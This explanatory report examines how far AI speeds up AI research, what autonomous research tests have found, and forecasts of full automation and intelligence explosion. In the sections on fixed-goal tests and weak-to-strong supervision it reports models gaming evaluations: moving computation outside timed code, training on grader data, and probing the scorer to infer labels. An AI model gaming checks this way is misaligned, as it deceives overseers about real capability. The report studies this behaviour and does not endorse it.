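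The fifth contribution is knowledge of the organisation. In a survey of 18 Anthropic staff, respondents listed understanding the company's priorities among the model's main weaknesses compared with an entry-level researcher, along with taste, verification and managing ambiguous, week-long tasks.

Only one of the 18 thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it an even chance of being able to after three months of work on the tools around it. Yet Anthropic's staff credited the same model with a fourfold gain in their own productivity. The sample of 18 is small, and newer models may have fewer of these weaknesses.

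These contributions can take very little time. Noticing that a training run has not finished may take a minute, so it barely affects 1 − f, but the whole result may depend on it.

### Why uplift may overstate what AI can do alone

Errors accumulate when nobody corrects them. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the result. An AI working alone succeeds 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the time. If a person catches nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of a ruinous mistake falls to 0.1% per step, and the project succeeds 90% of the time. With 500 steps, the AI succeeds 0.7% of the time alone and 61% of the time with the person's help. The person may spend only a few minutes on each step, but that time matters more as projects get longer.

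This calculation is too pessimistic if AI can catch its own mistakes. Mythos Preview often reached the right answer once a user told it to check, and a program could give that instruction instead. But automatic checks may not be enough. A user who twice asked the model to check the facts in a technical tutorial it was writing still found errors afterwards. The rate at which humans correct AI on real work measures the problem more directly than either example.

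Lack of direction would be harder to fix with checks, because an AI could run every experiment correctly and still use up compute on questions that don't matter.

AI may also speed up only the parts of research where success is easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process in which total compute is the sum of what two algorithms use. If each uses half the total and AI improves only one, overall efficiency can at most double, however good that algorithm becomes. Progress then speeds up briefly and stops unless AI also begins to improve the other algorithm. In assisted research, people can work on the other algorithm themselves.

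### Why uplift may understate it

If an AI did all of a researcher's work instantly and without mistakes, and she spent a quarter of her old working time reading the results, her uplift would be 4. That figure would depend entirely on how fast she reads, and her reading speed would no longer be a limit if she stopped reading the results. Human attention is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, so part of the uplift measured there probably reflects human speed.

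An AI that works alone can run for all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour week. If it is also four times as fast, it does about 17 weeks of human work in a week. Staff who leave agents running overnight already get some of this benefit, so their uplift includes part of it.

A company can also run many copies of an AI. Their research output would not grow in proportion to their number, because much of research has to happen in order and the copies would compete for experiment compute. But the researchers Forethought interviewed saw advantages that no human team has, such as being able to read the entire research literature and exchange ideas quickly. One interviewee thought copies might also avoid much of the inefficiency that poor communication and departments pursuing their own interests cause in large companies.

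An uplift study could fail to detect that an AI can work alone. Suppose an AI can do everything a researcher does, but at half the speed. If she handed her work over to it, the uplift would be 0.5, so she would do the work herself, and the study would find little or no gain. A company could still run a thousand copies of the AI on a thousand problems without any people.

Whether uplift overstates or understates what AI can do alone depends on whether AI can supply what human researchers now contribute. Until it can, an uplift of 4 may correspond to almost no output from AI alone, but afterwards it may correspond to far more than four times a researcher's output. Cotra describes parity as effectively having millions of researchers where there are now thousands. No single correction factor could turn uplift into an estimate of autonomous ability, because the factor would have to be near zero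 before AI can replace the human contributions and well above 1 after.

### Two readings of a high uplift

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automating AI research in July 2025. In the report, *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues write that some observers take the growing use of AI in AI research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others regard it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

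In economic models of research tasks, the second view could be right even if uplift is very high. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a range of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The speed of research depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how badly slow tasks hold back the rest. In his main example, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and a third of a fixed research budget initially goes to machines, which do half of the tasks.

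| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Productivity of machines | Progress per dollar, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | 2.25 |
| 25% | Unlimited | 4 |
| 90% | Unlimited | 225 |
| 100% | Same as before | 2.25 |

In the 25% row, tasks that used to take half the budget become free. Progress doubles because those tasks no longer hold back the rest, and doubles again because the freed money goes to the remaining tasks.

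Research can become four times as productive while people still do three quarters of their old tasks. Full automation by machines no better than today's would raise productivity only 2.25 times, and if the machines were barely worth using, it would bring no gain. Even a tenfold gain is possible with people still doing almost half of their old tasks. Ranking these cases by productivity gain would therefore give the wrong order for autonomy.

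Jones gives an example from his own field, economics. His computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take him a lifetime by hand. But economics has not sped up by the same factor, and computers don't do economics alone.

These figures measure progress per dollar, which differs from uplift per person because in the model a company can spend its savings on more researchers. Jones takes the elasticity of 0.5 from a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study compared teams of people and did not vary the machines. He adds that very capable AI could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research is partly like these fields, but it also needs experiments.

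However, Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that brilliant new ideas are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic says Claude is already good at this. Research taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. If so, rising uplift is a sign that the share of research that still needs humans is shrinking.

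But the same article describes a future in which people still set directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or 100,000. That would be a 100- to 1,000-fold parallel labour acceleration without autonomous research. Anthropic's argument about taste concerns what AI will learn next, and the size of the uplift gives it little support.

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reasoned that so much talent and compute already goes into improving models that AI could dramatically accelerate the work only with abilities broad enough to replace many senior researchers, or with extreme skill in a few core areas. It expected to notice such skill. If METR's October estimate is right, Anthropic's pace then roughly doubled while at least one of its researchers still described ideas as a bottleneck. That counts somewhat against the reasoning, unless the doubling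 came from one of those core areas.

In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt makes the best case for treating uplift as evidence of how near automation is. He calls uplift at AI companies one of the most relevant things to track. Convincing evidence of a serial labour acceleration of 4 would have cut his median forecast for parity in AI research from five years to two and a half. The delegation formula partly supports him, since an AI that helps only with coding could hardly produce a true serial labour acceleration of 4 if coding takes up half the week.

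However, his forecast would change mainly because he would conclude that AI is more capable than it had seemed. Someone else might conclude instead that AI of a given ability speeds up research more than expected, and they would barely change their view of how close AI is to working alone. The uplift figure doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Evidence that would separate them

Chan and colleagues propose having people alone, AI alone, and people with AI attempt the same research tasks, a comparison that uplift studies leave out. If people alone score 1 and people with AI score 4, a score of 0.2 for AI alone would support the view that AI is a tool, while a score of 3.5 would mean that people add little.

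They recommend fixing in advance what people in the mixed teams may do. If people may only review the AI's work, the gap between the mixed team and AI alone shows how much review helps. Other versions could let people choose the problem but not step in later, or split up the tasks but not check the results. Evaluators could then estimate the value of each human contribution separately, instead of combining them all in a single uplift figure.

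Company records could also help. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, which would show how much of the work they still do themselves. They also suggest comparing defect rates in AI output under different amounts of human oversight. If closely reviewed and barely reviewed work had the same defect rate, human review would not be adding much. Companies probably review their riskiest work most closely, so the comparison would have to use similar tasks.

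Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, but a list of tasks that still score 0 is better evidence of whether AI could work alone than the average score.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on what companies get from spending on AI agents, people, or a mix of both. Comparing AI and people at equal spending is fairer than comparing one AI with one person, because a slow AI may be cheap enough to run in large numbers.

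The result could still depend on the choice of tasks, because well-defined problems favour AI alone and ambiguous ones favour mixed teams. Chan and colleagues therefore want results across many kinds of task. Short tests would also miss errors that build up over weeks. Ordinary business is unlikely to supply the missing evidence, since Cotra expects that no company would bother to hand its research to barely adequate AI. Someone would have to give AI a real research programme and enough compute, then leave it alone for weeks, even after it seemed stuck.

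## What tests of AI research with little human help have found

The best-documented experiments are shorter than that, and people supplied part of the research in all of them. In the simplest ones, people supplied the goal, a starting program and a way to measure success, so the AI only had to improve the program.

### Fixed goals

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The faster code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

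This result doesn't make Mythos Preview 13 times as good as a researcher. Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a speedup of real training. Speedups also don't grow in proportion to effort. In a similar test on a kernel (a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip), Anthropic equates a 4x speedup with one hour of human work, 200x with eight hours and 300x with forty.

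| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel (best result) | 252× | 190× | 399× | 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 |
| Speeding up training code (average) | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4× in 4 to 8 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 | 5.3 in 40 hours |
| Training a four-legged robot (best score) | 19 | 21 | 31 | 12 in 4 hours |
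| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% in 40 hours |

Mythos Preview beats the human reference on every task except the compiler. Anthropic designed these tests to rule out dangerous abilities. A model that fails them probably couldn't speed up AI research much, but one that passes may still lack other abilities that research needs. Scores also depend on the tools a model is given. Opus 4.6 reached 427 on the kernel task with an experimental set of tools, more than twice its result with the standard set.

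Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In the training-code test, it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting test, it found the data the grader used and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the trials its checks had flagged, and people reviewed every top-scoring trial. So even with a fixed goal and an automatic score, people still had to decide whether a result was real, because an AI that kept whatever scored highest would have kept the fake results too.

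One of Anthropic's outside partners tested models on something closer to research, an unpublished machine-learning task whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, and Opus 4.6 found two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with those four ideas, implement them and test them. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it ran out of time, but also because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The task was unusually easy to check, and because people had already solved it, a solution was certain to exist, which isn't true of most research questions.

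### An open problem with a human-made score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an unsolved problem, weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. The labels contain many mistakes, and the aim is to train the strong model to outperform the weak one. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

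The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (best possible result − teacher's result)

The best possible result is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible result is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

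Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days (800 agent-hours) and recovered 97%. The agents proposed ideas, designed and ran experiments, and shared findings and code on a forum. They cost about $18,000, which would pay two researchers about $1,290 a day each for seven days.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The researchers were adapting published methods to get a baseline, while the agents were free to invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. With enough attempts, anyone will eventually get a good score partly by luck, and some agents deliberately trained with many random starting values and kept the best result. But luck can't explain most of the difference, because the best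 method also worked on new kinds of data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The second method the team tried on new data recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened the results on coding.

The agents also found ways to get good scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer, which was usually right.
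- On coding, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off which ones worked.
- Some agents changed a single answer, submitted again and used the change in score to work out the correct label.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When the researchers patched the test environment, the agents found new tricks. A strict enough limit on submissions, such as ten over hundreds of hours, suppressed this cheating but would also have made honest work much harder. The researchers disqualified the results in which they caught cheating.

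### Why the result did not carry over to a large model

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems. The idea improved the result by 0.5 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

The method tries to correct the weak teacher's mistakes before the student learns from them:

1. It asks the strong model, before any training, which of two answers is better, and records how strongly the model prefers one.
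2. It uses these preferences to estimate when the teacher is likely to be wrong.
3. It combines the teacher's labels with the strong model's preferences to produce corrected labels.
4. It trains the strong model on the corrected labels, then uses the trained model to correct them again.

The first step failed on the production data. Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to show which labels were wrong, so the later steps had little useful information. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was their prompt, which asked only for a one-word choice between A and B. Letting the model reason before choosing might have produced clearer preferences.

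Anthropic says the method it tried on Sonnet 4 was the agents' most effective. But Wen and colleagues describe a method that had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, compared with 97% for the best method. If their account is right, the failure on Sonnet 4 shows little about whether the best method would work on a large model.

The more general problem is that the agents searched for whatever worked on one dataset and one pair of small models. This can favour tricks that depend on those models. It can also reject good ideas, since methods that need a capable model mostly failed on the small ones but might work on larger ones. The score also left out other requirements of production systems, such as using hardware efficiently.

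Anthropic suggests that trying very many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. The agents did succeed in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. But each training run in this experiment took less than two hours. If ideas can only be judged in large experiments, a company won't have enough compute to try hundreds of them, so taste matters more.

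In a later example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, with "only high-level human input", trained a model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller. That description could cover very different degrees of autonomy, because the input could be anything from choosing the topic to suggesting the approach that led to the result.

### Choosing the next step

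The tests described so far mostly show whether AI can reach a goal. Anthropic also tested whether AI can decide what to do next in the middle of an investigation. It picked 129 moments from Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026. At each one, a researcher had taken a detour, such as following a false lead about why a training run kept crashing. Various Claude models saw the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

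The judge preferred the step from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the step from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which the researcher could have done better, which makes the model look good. If two equally skilled researchers each choose badly a fifth of the time, independently of each other, the second will have chosen well at 80% of the moments when the first chose badly. Mythos Preview could therefore beat the researchers at 64% of the chosen moments and still have worse judgement than they do. The 80% figure would be lower if both researchers tended to go wrong at the same difficult moments.

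To check whether the judge was biased towards models, Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it did not simply favour them. The two results also allow a rough estimate for ordinary research:

model preferred = 0.64 × share of detours + 0.20 × share of strong choices

If a fifth of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, the judge would prefer the model about 29% of the time. It would prefer the model more than half the time only if detours made up more than two thirds of the decisions. This assumes that every decision is either a detour or strong, and that the 20% preference rate for strong decisions applies to Mythos Preview.

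In both versions, the model chose a single step and never had to work with the results. A researcher working alone also has to notice when the last several steps have made no progress. The test could measure this only if the model continued from its own choices.

METR's open-ended tests come closer to this. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a separate open-ended research task, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and misjudged which information mattered most. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

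METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1 on Sunlight, a task in which the model conducts open-ended research and writes a report. It also used Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. By late September, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than its predecessor on tasks whose results are easy to verify, largely because of its performance in the speedrun. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this.

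These judgements are based less and less on tests that the models fail. METR's 38 tasks were too easy to show the limits of Mythos 5's abilities. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Tasks that are easy to score become too easy first, which leaves open-ended tasks, where evaluators may disagree about what a good result is.

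### AI in companies' everyday research

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction. Some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher several days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the company's agents write.

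OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI says people would still supervise it, so its research would not be fully autonomous.

OpenAI also measured how often its researchers step in to help agents. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents failed at other tasks even when people could step in.

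An intervention may take only a few minutes, but a longer project is more likely to need one. If a project consists of five such tasks in a row, each with a 50% chance of needing no intervention, only about 3% of projects would finish without one. This estimate would be too low if some of the interventions were unnecessary, or if some projects needed a lot of help and others none.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Those tasks are probably harder to check, so people may have had to step in on them more often.

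Anthropic's figures are more favourable. By May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. A session counts as a success only if the agent clearly completed the task without needing corrections. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

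The two companies' figures are hard to compare. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long a person would need, while Anthropic sorted them by how vague the problem was. Many of Anthropic's sessions may also have been short. Success was unusually easy to judge in the crash case, because the jobs either ran or crashed. Where success is less clear, a researcher who accepts a plausible but wrong explanation has no reason to correct the agent, so the session may count as a success.

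Anthropic investigated claims that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions and found that the contributions were smaller than first claimed. In some cases, reconstructing the full sequence of events left it unclear who deserved the credit. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only claims in the model's favour. Nobody searched as carefully for cases in which a person had taken credit for something the AI found, so the correction may have gone too far. Still, first impressions of an autonomous discovery are clearly unreliable, even among people who work with the model every day.

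### Results that anyone can check

Mathematical proofs avoid most of these problems because a proof is either valid or not, whoever produced it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or translate it into a form that a computer can verify line by line. The goal and the main ideas came from mathematicians, who had already proved the theorem.

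The model also solved two problems in black hole physics that people had posed but not solved.

The black-hole results are evidence against the idea that AI can only carry out ideas people have already had. They are weaker evidence about AI research as a whole, where a technique can pass every small test and still fail on a large model, as the weak-to-strong method did. A proof checker can't detect such a failure in advance. A company has to run the larger experiment, and someone has to choose which techniques to test that way.

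### AI alone, people alone and both together

None of these experiments includes all three groups that Chan and colleagues proposed comparing. The weak-to-strong study comes closest, because Wen and colleagues also ran the agents without giving them starting directions.

| Test | People | AI without human guidance during the task | AI with human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | 4× in 4 to 8 hours | 52× | Not tested |
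| Weak-to-strong supervision | 23% | Just under 69% | 97% |
| Next step at a detour | Judge preferred it 36% of the time | Judge preferred it 64% of the time | Not tested |
| Next step at a strong choice | About 80% | About 20% | Not tested |

The guidance in the second row was a vague suggestion to each agent, such as to try changing the weight given to different training examples. Without it, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas, and their best result recovered about two thirds of the gap, almost three times the researchers' 23%. The nine suggestions, which take very little time to write, raised that to nearly all of the gap.

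More guidance did not always help. In early trials, the agents did worse when the team made them follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. Without it, they first ran experiments that needed little compute and committed to full training only if those worked. The agents also did much worse when given a list of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance. So a single comparison between AI alone and AI with people could show that people help a lot or that they make results worse, depending on what the people do.

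In the last two rows, a researcher who could always recognise the better of two next steps would outperform both the researcher alone and the model alone. It is unknown whether real researchers can do this, because Anthropic's judge knew how each session had ended, information a researcher would not have when choosing.

### The parts that have worked without people

AI can now write, run and improve experiments towards a measurable goal without help, and on some tasks it does far better than a skilled person does in a day. It can also come up with new ideas and test them, at least when experiments need few resources and the score is hard to cheat. In mathematics, it has turned an existing human proof into one that a computer can check.

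There is much weaker evidence that AI can decide which problem to work on, what to measure, whether a good score is real, and which small results will hold up at a larger scale. People did these things in the weak-to-strong study, and METR saw Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success when it had to pick its own. AI may be taking over some of the checking. Anthropic found that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers had missed and that had caused past failures of its website.

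## Forecasting autonomous research without extrapolating uplift

Once AI does nearly all of the research, comparing people's productivity with and without it is of little use to forecasters. Some forecasters therefore write separate equations for full automation. Others try to predict when full automation will arrive, and use today's uplift only as a starting value.

### Counting researchers without people

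An intelligence explosion is an acceleration in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, begin with the size of an automated workforce:

number of AI researchers = tokens a company can generate per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day

OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper counts as a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. Leading companies employ thousands.

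This calculation uses no uplift figure, but it assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher costs no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI stops serving customers.

The headcount also exaggerates the gain in speed. Going from 4,000 researchers to 20 million is a 5,000-fold increase. An exponent of 0.3 roughly fits Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment for very large companies, and it makes this increase equivalent to the original staff working 13 times as fast. With experiment compute fixed, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 converts that into algorithmic progress about 4 times as fast. This calculation stretches both rules far beyond their intended range, and it leaves out any advantage AI has in speed or quality of thought.

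### How progress could feed on itself

To model what happens next, Chan, Winter and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, or how much a company gets out of its computing power, dA/dt is the speed at which A improves, and E is research labour. The exponents have these meanings:

- λ (lambda) is the return to labour. Doubling the labour multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^λ.
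- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If labour stays the same, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β.

With human researchers, E depends on hiring. Under full automation it depends on A. If researchers find a way to run the same AI on half the computing power, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. If they make training more efficient instead, the company gets better AI researchers rather than more of them. The paper treats this as an equal gain in labour, while calling the assumption potentially questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant, so

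dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = c × A^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, even without more people or chips. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, software keeps improving, but at a falling rate. Economists usually give the ratio r = λ ÷ β, the returns to research effort, and ask whether it exceeds 1.

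For a numerical example, the paper averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates from the history of three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time in which software progress now doubles training efficiency.

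| Doublings of A | Software quality | Months since full automation | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 12.6 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| 8.5 | 360 | 17.1 | 10 |

After about 17 months, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

The equation can't hold for much longer than that, because it implies infinitely many doublings within the first 19 months. A practical problem arises earlier, because training a leading model can take three months or more, and each doubling from the third onwards takes less time than that. A company would have to keep improving the models it already had, or learn to train new ones much faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how far either can go.

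The example also assumes that progress starts at today's pace, with no immediate gain from replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers. If automation immediately doubled the pace, every time in the table would halve. The times are longer if software efficiency only triples each year, with the first doubling taking 7.6 months and the tenfold acceleration taking 29 months.

The value of r matters even more. Keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months gives:

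| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never (the pace halves after 30 months) |
| 1 | Never (the pace stays constant) |
| 1.2 | 31 months |
| 1.39 (the example above) | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 9 months |

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of their three 90% intervals extend below 1. The widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The available data therefore can't show whether full automation would lead to an explosion or a slowdown.

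There are reasons to expect errors in both directions. The estimates come from years when compute was also growing fast, and some ideas only help at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Crediting such gains to labour alone makes r too high for a company whose compute has stopped growing. But most estimates omit improvements outside the first stage of training, which could make r too low. And if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, better AI would add more to research labour than E = kA implies.

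The equation leaves out limits on compute and data. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. AI agents can generate their own training data where results are quick to check, as in coding, but biology may need slow real-world experiments.

### Acceleration before full automation

Cunningham and colleagues' three-part condition for self-sustaining acceleration is more general because it also applies while people still do some of the work. If research effort grows in proportion to software quality (E = kA), two of the three parts multiply to 1, leaving only the return to research.

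They put that return at about 1, so full automation would keep progress at a constant pace instead of making it ten times as fast in 17 months. Even this may be optimistic, because their measure of research effort includes experiment compute, which would not grow with the number of AI researchers. If labour has Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, the product falls to 0.55 and progress slows.

The two papers therefore differ much more on what follows full automation than their similar equations suggest. Both rely on rough historical growth rates, and neither uses numbers from inside an AI company.

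Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate how research effort responds to AI ability without using uplift:

rise in research effort per index point = γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI

γ (gamma) measures the value of a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index relative to running more copies. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so one point is worth about as much as 15–30% more copies. Acceleration sustains itself when research effort rises by more than 15% per point. If γ is 0.3, a company crosses that threshold once it spends half of its research budget on running AI; if γ is 0.15, it would have to spend nearly all of it.

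No company has published the share of its research compute used to run internal coding agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, but the growth figure doesn't show how large it is now.

The growth in that share is some of the better evidence for acceleration, since a company would be unlikely to multiply its use of agents so quickly if they contributed nothing. Cunningham and colleagues also cite forecasts. Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor autonomously. In August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%. These questions are too different to compare the forecasts directly,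 and the August 2025 forecasts predate most of this year's evidence.

Their most serious argument against acceleration is that better algorithms may need more training compute to be of any use. They illustrate this with a deliberately extreme rule:

ability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If both are 10, ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves ability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. A company with millions of excellent AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips would soon stop improving.

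Progress could also accelerate only in narrow abilities. An AI that is good at optimising code against a measurable target can improve its own ability to do so, while getting better only slowly at work that is harder to check. Scores on AI research benchmarks might then rise explosively with little effect elsewhere. But a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way to learn, which would lead to broad abilities.

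Some limits have nothing to do with research. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the United States because of local opposition.

### Separating coding from research taste

A forecast also needs a date for automation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's model, which tracks coding and research taste as separate skills. Taste here means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

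The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding while people still choose the experiments. This stage ends at a milestone called Automated Coder, when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, and human researchers become obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself.

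If a company is short of compute, faster coding stops helping once experiments are ready sooner than there are chips to run them. Better taste still helps when the number of experiments is fixed, because it makes each one more valuable. The fastest scenarios come from what the project calls a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI ability quicker than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

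An uplift study can help with the first stage, but a gain from faster coding doesn't measure research taste. The forecasters use separate parameters for taste and set them largely by judgement. Some of the forecasters recently raised their estimates because of an unpublished test by P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans in research taste. The test uses tasks with verifiable answers, so it may miss the kind of judgement that AI still seems to lack.

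### What changes when present uplift changes

The project originally estimated the date of Automated Coder from the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) instead gives most weight to coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. This part of the forecast therefore extrapolates uplift, but only as far as the automation of coding.

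A simplified version has three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at regular intervals:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift at Automated Coder − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, uses an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Other inputs give:

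| Coding uplift today | Months, if the gain doubles every 5 months | Months, if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | 32 |
| 2 | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 |

The lowest figure comes from METR's second trial, and the highest from Anthropic's October staff polls. Varying present uplift across the range of published estimates can change the waiting time more than tenfold. The final threshold matters much less. Setting it at 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months.

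The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys showed coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain, meaning uplift minus 1, rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. The forecasters lengthen the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it further out of respect for colleagues who think uplift is growing more slowly.

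They argue that exaggeration by staff would not affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had been increasing. That is true if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate the whole uplift by one. Dividing both survey figures by 1.49, the error in METR's first trial, turns 1.25 into 0.84 and 4 into 2.7. The gain is then negative at first, so it has no doubling time.

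A higher uplift would shorten the forecast of Redwood Research's Greenblatt by more than this formula implies. His best guess for research engineering uplift was about 1.75. Raising that to 4 in the formula, with a 5-month doubling time, shortens the wait from 23 months to 13. His own median would have fallen from 4 years to 1.3 if he had believed the true serial labour acceleration was 4, almost entirely because he would have concluded that AI was already further along.

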